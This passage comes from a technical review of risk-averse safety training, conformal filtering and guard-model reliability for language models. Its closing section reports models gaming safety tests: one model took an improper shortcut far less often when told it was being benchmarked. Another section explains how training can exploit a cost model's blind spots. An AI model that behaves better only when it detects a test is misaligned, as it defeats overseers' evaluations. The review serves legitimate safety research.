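| Uniform | 92% ± 5 | 38.0%, 22.2%, 39.8% |
| VaR, near the 90% quantile | 88% ± 10 | 39.6%, 28.6%, 31.8% |
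| Safe RLHF | 93% | – |

The exponential, power, Wang and linear weightings all rise gradually towards the worst responses. Two of the new method's seven versions produced fewer safe responses than Safe RLHF, contrary to the claim that the method "consistently" produces more than the baselines. Uniform weighting scored 92% and VaR weighting 88%, against 93% for Safe RLHF, and both varied a lot between runs.

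CVaR weighting gave the best result on the test prompts. Its average cost was higher than Safe RLHF's, but its worst tenth was better, as the weighting is designed to achieve. On HarmBench, its lead of 28.6% to 24.9% is smaller than the variation between runs, which was 7 or 8 points for each figure. The power and exponential versions had clearer leads there. The reward model also scored Safe RLHF's answers higher than those of the CVaR, VaR and linear versions, so some of their extra safety may have reduced helpfulness.

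Two features of the set-up limit what we can conclude about the weights. Safe RLHF used a different reinforcement learning algorithm. The cost model also learned only from rankings, so its zero point is again arbitrary, and moving it could change every percentage in the "safe" column.

### Training on the worst responses

A simpler way to optimise the tail is to discard the highest-scoring responses from each training batch. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) does this with a single reward model and no separate cost. Its method updates the policy only on the fraction α of responses with the lowest rewards.

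Training on only the worst responses from the start would leave the model with few examples of success, so Chaudhary and colleagues begin with whole batches and gradually drop the best responses until only the worst share remains. They also start from a model already trained on positive or non-toxic text.

They tested the method on completing film reviews positively and continuing toxic text without toxicity. The table gives the average score for completions of the most negative or toxic prompts, where higher is better:

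| Task and model | Ordinary RLHF | Risk-averse RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, GPT-2 | −1.16 ± 0.37 | −0.44 ± 0.51 |
| Jigsaw toxic comments, GPT-2 | 1.69 ± 0.03 | 2.06 ± 0.06 |
| RealToxicityPrompts, GPT-2 | 2.56 ± 0.08 | 2.83 ± 0.05 |
| Film reviews, GPT-J (one run) | −1.51 | −1.11 |

The gains on toxic text are large compared with the variation across three runs, but the gain on film reviews is less certain. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a sample of real text, rose slightly, from 44.3 to 47.4 for GPT-2 and from 22.1 to 23.0 for GPT-J.

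In training, "tail" means the responses with the lowest rewards, but the evaluation uses it to mean the hardest prompts and averages over all the completions. A model could do well on that average and still occasionally write something very toxic, so the table does not directly measure the CVaR that the method is supposed to improve.

The method also must be retrained for each value of α. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, September 2026) makes α an input, so users can choose the level of caution when they run the model. Its objective applies the hinge formula for CVaR to rewards that include the KL term, and a small network predicts the threshold for each prompt and each α. This method calculates CVaR for each prompt and then averages over prompts, so a very safe tail on one prompt can still offset a dangerous tail on another.

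Liu and colleagues trained a model with only 70 million parameters at α = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, then tested it at the levels in between. On the Safe RLHF data, the score is the negative of the cost, so higher is safer:

| Model | Worst 20% | Worst 40% | Worst 60% | Worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −2.83 | −2.66 | −2.60 | −2.38 |
| Trained only for α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 6.62 | 7.55 | 8.74 |
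| Trained only for α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 8.68 | 9.06 | 9.14 |
| A separate model for each level | 8.58 | 8.73 | 9.10 | 9.21 |
| One adjustable model | 8.54 | 8.71 | 9.08 | 9.19 |

The adjustable model nearly matches four separately trained ones. However, the model trained only for α = 0.1 scores within 0.06 of the adjustable model in every column, well inside the run-to-run variation of about 0.2. Judged by harm score alone, training only for the worst tenth would therefore work about as well. The argument for an adjustable α is that too much caution makes answers less useful, which a harm score doesn't measure.

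Another language model judged the answers for safety, which makes the result less dependent on the cost model. The separately trained models won 52.5% to 56.4% of comparisons with the adjustable one. Liu and colleagues also prove that performance between the training levels is close to the best possible if the levels are close enough together and training nearly reaches the optimum at each. For a neural network, they prove only that training converges to a stationary point, which may be far from that optimum.

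### Setting a threshold after training

Conformal risk control leaves the model alone and adjusts a filter around it. Suppose a program blocks every response whose harm score exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold lets fewer harmful responses through but blocks more useful ones. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, show how to choose the threshold from n labelled examples. One takes the least strict setting that satisfies

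(total loss on the n examples + B)/(n + 1) ≤ α

where B is the largest possible loss on one example. In this formula, α is the permitted average loss rather than a share of worst cases.

For example, let the loss be 1 when a harmful response gets through and 0 otherwise, and let α be 1%. With 999 labelled responses, the total loss may be at most 9, since (9 + 1)/1,000 = 1%. With 99 responses, no harmful response may get through. With 50, even a total loss of 0 gives 1/51, which is above 1%, so the filter has to block everything.

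The extra B stands for the unknown loss of the next response. If all n + 1 responses are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the next one is equally likely to be any of them, so its expected loss is the average over all n + 1. The rule keeps that average below α even if the unknown loss is as large as possible.

The theorem requires a bounded loss that never rises as the filter becomes stricter. A hinge on excess harm can qualify, such as the amount by which people's harm rating for a released response exceeds a limit, with zero for blocked responses. The guarantee holds even if the harm score that drives the filter is inaccurate, because the loss is calculated from people's ratings. A poor score only means the filter has to block more safe responses.

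The guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new examples, so a filter calibrated once may exceed the limit. Angelopoulos and colleagues set a 10% limit on the share of missed tumour pixels in medical images, using 1,000 calibration images. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the share averaged 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. If the results were roughly normally distributed, about 45% of the splits exceeded the limit, though part of that variation comes from the limited number of test images.

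The meaning of the guarantee also depends on which responses are in the denominator. *CORA* (2026) applies the method to AI agents that operate a phone, and executes an action only if its risk score is below the threshold. The loss is 1 if an action is both harmful and executed, so the guarantee limits harmful executions as a share of all proposed actions. The paper interprets α = 1% as meaning that at most 1% of autonomous actions are harmful on average, which doesn't follow. If an agent proposes 1,000 actions and executes 100, of which 10 are harmful, the harmful executions are 1% of proposed actions but 10% of executed ones.

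The share of executed actions that are harmful is harder to control because a stricter filter can increase it. If a filter releases ten responses and one is harmful, the share is 10%. A stricter setting that removes five safe responses raises it to 20%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their rule can fail almost completely for losses that can either rise or fall as the filter gets stricter. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the rule to cases where leaving out one example hardly affects the result.

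*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) uses a stricter guarantee, which limits the average loss among released answers with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data. It checks thresholds from strictest to loosest and stops at the first one that fails a statistical test. This needs no correction for repeated testing, because a mistake can only happen if the first threshold that is actually too loose passes its test, and the probability of that is at most δ. Retraining a model until it passes, by contrast, continues after failures and stops at the first success.

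This stronger guarantee takes more data. With the paper's standard bound and δ = 0.1, certifying an error rate of at most 5% requires about 600 released answers, and certifying 1% requires about 15,000, even if every answer is correct.

A calibrated filter can limit the tail as well. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) sets a threshold on a machine score to control the tail of a human toxicity score. Its experiments used Llama 2 7B to generate 40 responses per prompt. An existing toxicity classifier stood in for human raters, and a copy retrained on a biased sample provided the machine score. The experiments therefore test the method on only one kind of disagreement between two classifiers, which may be quite different from disagreement between a classifier and people.

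## Whether a low harm score means little harm

A filter calibrated on people's ratings can compensate for a poor harm score by blocking more responses, but a training penalty has no such correction. A hinge gives no penalty to a harmful response with a low score, and it pushes the policy away from a harmless response with a high score.

Most recent measurements of these errors concern guard models, which are language models trained to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe, and general chatbots acting as judges. A cost model is a similar network that outputs a number, so the results apply to it only by analogy.

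### Agreement with human labels

Agreement can be high on familiar data. In *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), the small OpenAI model GPT-5-Nano matched the human labels on 91.9% of 16,422 responses from PKU-SafeRLHF, which supplied training data for many of the methods above. On WildGuardMix, another labelled collection, it matched 93.0% of 11,708. Raw agreement flatters a judge when most labels are the same, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa:

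κ = (agreement − agreement expected by chance)/(1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.838 on PKU-SafeRLHF and 0.766 on WildGuardMix. Raw agreement was higher on WildGuardMix, but kappa was lower because chance alone would produce about 70% agreement there, compared with about 50% on PKU-SafeRLHF.

This matters most when a model is already fairly safe. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) used two judges to label 400 answers from a safety-trained model. Meta's Llama Guard flagged 62 of them. A judge based on DeepSeek labeled 26 of those 62 safe and flagged 13 others. The two judges agreed on 90% of the answers, but labeling every answer safe would have matched Llama Guard on 84.5%. The harmful share is 9% if both judges must flag an answer and 19% if one is enough.

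Automated harm ratings agree with human ratings to widely varying degrees. In *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen3Guard matched the human majority on 95 of 100 answers. In *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), language-model judges matched human raters only 62% to 71% of the time, and less than 60% on self-harm. *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025) reports 77.67% agreement between Llama Guard 3 and its human raters, who agreed with one another 75.48% of the time. A classifier can hardly do much better than that, because people disagree about what counts as harmful.

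Judges also differ in what they measure. Some assess whether a response complied with a harmful request, and others whether the text falls into a listed hazard category. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) compared seven judges and found that their overall agreement, measured by kappa, was about 0.23. Agreement between pairs of judges ranged from 0.033, almost chance, to 0.668. A developer who swaps one judge for another may therefore change the definition of harm as well as the accuracy of the measurement.

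### Harmless text that sounds dangerous

A question about how to "kill" a computer process is harmless, but a classifier that relies on alarming words may flag it. Pandit and colleagues report this weakness in Safe RLHF's cost model, which gave high costs to harmless responses containing words such as "lock picking".

Guard models differ widely in how often they flag harmless prompts. *Exstill* (2026) tested several on the harder harmless prompts in OR-Bench. Llama Guard 4 flagged 10.6% of them, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard 82.2%, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard 90.5%. The paper's own guard flagged 7.2%, although its F1 score for catching harmful content was within one point of Qwen3Guard's. Its makers had an interest in this comparison, but it shows that two guards with similar F1 scores can flag very different shares of alarming but harmless prompts.

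False alarms can also increase with the number of suspicious words. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) used harmless prompts containing one, two or three words typical of attempts to hijack a model's instructions. IBM's Granite guard flagged 1.77% of the prompts with one such word and 10.62% of those with three. Qwen3Guard flagged 0% and 3.54%, far below its false-alarm rate on OR-Bench.

Arbiter, a guard from *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026), wrongly flagged only 4.8% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. But a guard can easily get a low false-alarm rate by flagging very little. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten guards and found that the Llama Guard models passed 97% to 99% of harmless prompts but caught only 4.5% to 21.8% of harmful ones.

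### New rules, languages and disguises

A cost model has to score unfamiliar text as soon as the policy starts to change, and again when the public starts to use the policy. Three studies tested the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard on material unlike the standard benchmarks. Young wrote 145 new prompts, many of which present a harmful request as business or research. *BabelSafe* (2026) derived safety rules from AI regulations in several regions and wrote requests that break those rules, first plainly and then in professional or bureaucratic language. *HINTBench* (2026) used records of AI agents that went wrong during long tasks without being attacked.

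| Test | Qwen3Guard-8B |
|---|---|
| Young, public prompts | 91.0% labelled correctly |
| Young, new prompts | 33.8% labelled correctly |
| *BabelSafe*, plain requests | 44% of violations caught |
| *BabelSafe*, reworded requests | 4% of violations caught |
| *BabelSafe*, responses | 3% of violations caught |
| *HINTBench*, partial agent records | under 2% of unsafe runs caught |

Young suspects that the public prompts had leaked into the guards' training data. That may be so, but the public set also includes hundreds of ordinary conversations, which are easy to label, while 135 of the 145 new prompts are harmful. The drop was also small for one of the Granite guards, which lost only 6.5 points.

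The *BabelSafe* figures partly measure a mismatch of rules, because Qwen3Guard was trained on one definition of harm and tested on another. gpt-oss-safeguard, which accepts written rules, was given the relevant rule with each item and caught 94% of the plain requests, 72% of the reworded ones and 44% of the responses. The correct labels also came from language models, and people agreed with those labels 81.6% of the time. Even so, the test resembles a company applying an existing cost model under new rules.

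A guard's accuracy also varies with language. Every family of guards in *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a test for African languages, scored highest in English. For Chinese, *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ran seven guards on 37,660 responses from four models. No guard had both the fewest misses and the fewest false alarms on disguised requests. All seven caught fewer violations when the disguise hid a phrase in the first characters of separate pieces of text. The four models also failed most often on these requests. By the study's counts, the two disguises of this kind produced about a quarter of all the unsafe responses. An average error rate doesn't show whether a guard misses more violations on the same requests where the policy fails most often.

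Attacks can lower accuracy further. *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 guards on reasoning models. PolyGuard-8B missed 9.58% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 9.11% of harmless ones, one of the better balances between the two errors. Under one type of attack, its F1 score on final responses was only 29.89%.

Even a guard's general strictness depends on the test. Google's ShieldGemma models had far more false alarms than misses in *TRACE*, but in *HINTBench* the 9-billion-parameter version caught only 0.25% of unsafe runs. A threshold chosen on one kind of text may therefore be much too strict or much too loose on another.

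Moving the threshold helps only if harmful responses tend to have higher scores than harmless ones. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked this with 6,642 human labels on responses that four open models gave to harmful requests, most of them under attack. For one judge and one model, the chance that a harmful response scored higher than a harmless one was between 48% and 64%, depending on the attack, and at 50% no threshold is useful. Averaging several judges' scores didn't help much, because the judges often made the same mistakes.

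These results cover only difficult cases. To save effort, the researchers labelled only responses that another classifier had already flagged, which removed most of the obvious refusals. The results are therefore weak evidence of accuracy on ordinary text. They also can't be used to estimate how much harm the first classifier missed, which is the error that matters most for a low score.

Best-of-N, one of the attacks in the study, generates up to 10,000 responses to variations of a request and keeps the one that a judge rates most harmful. In one comparison it looked like the strongest attack, but after correction for the judge's false alarms it had the lowest success rate. Selecting for high scores had mostly found harmless responses that the judge mistakenly rated harmful. Safety training selects for low scores, so it can favor harmful responses that the judge mistakenly rates harmless.

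### Selection at the limit

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 equally likely responses, 600 have a true cost of −3, 200 have a cost of −1, 160 have a cost of 1 and 40 have a cost of 3. A positive cost means real harm, so 20% of the responses are harmful. The limit is zero. The cost model's score equals the true cost half the time, and is 2 points too low or 2 points too high a quarter of the time each.

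| Score | Responses | Truly harmful | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 150 | 0 | 0% |
| −3 | 350 | 0 | 0% |
| −1 | 290 | 40 | 14% |
| 1 | 140 | 90 | 64% |
| 3 | 60 | 60 | 100% |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 100% |

If the policy gives all 790 responses below the limit equally often, 40/790 of its answers are harmful, or about 5%, down from 20%. But the hinge penalty is the same for all these responses, while the reward often differs. A cautious answer to a risky question scores far below the limit and may be less helpful, so the reward can push the policy towards the limit. If the policy gives only responses with a score of −1, the harmful share rises to 14%.

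The harmful share can rise well beyond that, because the reward model's score may depend on content that the cost model missed. Suppose helpfulness increases with true harm, as it does for thorough answers to dangerous questions, and the policy makes a response four times as likely for each step up in true cost. Among the responses scored below the limit, 600 have a true cost of −3, 150 have a true cost of −1 and 40 have a true cost of 1. Their total weights are 600, 150 × 4 = 600 and 40 × 16 = 640, so the harmful share is 640/1,840, or 35%. This policy produces more harm than the reference policy, even though all its answers have a cost score below zero and a hinge penalty of zero.

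With stronger optimisation, the share approaches 100% because the 40 harmful responses are the most helpful of those accepted. A larger penalty weight has no effect on them because it multiplies a penalty of zero.

Lowering the limit to −2 excludes all the harmful responses in this example, because the score is never more than 2 too low. It also reduces the number of harmless responses that meet the limit from 750 to 500. In practice, the score's errors have no known maximum and may be larger on unfamiliar text, so a safety distance usually reduces the problem without eliminating it.

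### Over-optimisation of learned scores

The same thing happens to reward models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao and colleagues used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judgment. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then optimised policies to score well on the smaller models. As a policy moved away from the reference policy, the gold reward at first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence between them. It then fell, even though the policy was still being optimised for the smaller model's score.

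More preference data should allow more optimisation, but the 2022 study found no clean rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, they prove that

gain in true reward ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

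The K part holds because a policy that stays close to the reference can't favour the best responses very strongly. For the M part, M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so the policy can at best pick the highest of roughly 2pM random normal draws. The expected value of that maximum grows very slowly as M increases.

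With p = 0.01, increasing the number of comparisons from 3,000 to 300,000 raises the data limit from 2.9σ to 4.2σ. With 300,000 comparisons, moving more than about 8.7 nats from the reference can't raise the bound further, but it still gives the policy more room to exploit errors. The theory assumes that the rewards of different responses are independent, which isn't true in practice, and only p accounts for what a reward model learns about similar texts.

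Experiments by Aouad and colleagues support the form of the rule. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gains. The experiments measured general answer quality rather than harm.

The KL term protects a harm limit less than one might expect. The 35% policy in the worked example is about 0.8 nats from the reference. A policy that gives only harmful responses the classifier misses needs a divergence of at least log(1/q), where q is the probability of such responses under the reference. For the example's q of 4%, that is 3.2 nats. A divergence of 8.7 nats is enough for a policy to give only responses of a kind that makes up one in 6,000 of the reference's responses. Training can therefore make a classifier's rare mistakes common, and measuring its error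 rate on the reference policy's responses doesn't detect this.

### The threshold in Llama 2

Meta published a safety threshold for one of its released models in *Llama 2* (2023). It trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, with higher safety scores for safer responses, and combined them as follows:

- If the prompt carried a tag for possible risk, or the safety score was below 0.15, the reward was the safety score.
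- Otherwise the reward was the helpfulness score.

On Meta's safety test set, the threshold had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55, so 89% of the responses it flagged were unsafe, but it missed 45% of the unsafe ones. When a missed response answered an untagged prompt, as in the worked example, training rewarded it for helpfulness alone. This made the tags an important second safeguard. Precision also depends on the share of unsafe responses in the test set, so it would be lower on everyday conversations, where harm is rarer.

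Llama 2's rule switches between the safety score and the helpfulness score at a threshold. Meta converted each score p to log(p/(1 − p)) before a final rescaling. A response with a safety score of 0.14 therefore had a reward of −1.8. With a safety score of 0.16 and a helpfulness score of 0.9, it would have had a reward of 2.2. A small measurement error at the threshold could change the reward by 4, whereas a hinge penalty would change only slightly.

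To guard against over-optimisation, Meta also collected new human preferences in batches, retrained its reward models on them, and compared their scores with those of a more general reward model. It had not seen the scores diverge and suggested that the repeated updates might be why. Fresh labels on the current policy's responses can correct a cost model in the same way, provided that labellers also review responses with low cost scores.

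### Behaviour in tests and in use

Even an accurate score describes only the responses that a model gave during the test, and recent models increasingly recognise tests. In November 2026, peralice (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into an improper shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt said that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the figures were 57% and 53%. peralice calls the result tentative, and it comes from adding one sentence to one task. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that a research lab found awareness of being tested rose in Chinese models from almost nothing to near American levels within a few months. The UK's AI Security Institute, which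 tests models before release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Statistical safety tests already depend on their prompts coming from the same source as users' prompts, and they now also depend on the model being unable to tell the two apart. In the Fable 5.2 experiment, a test whose prompt identified it as a benchmark would have understated the rate of cheating by a factor of about five.
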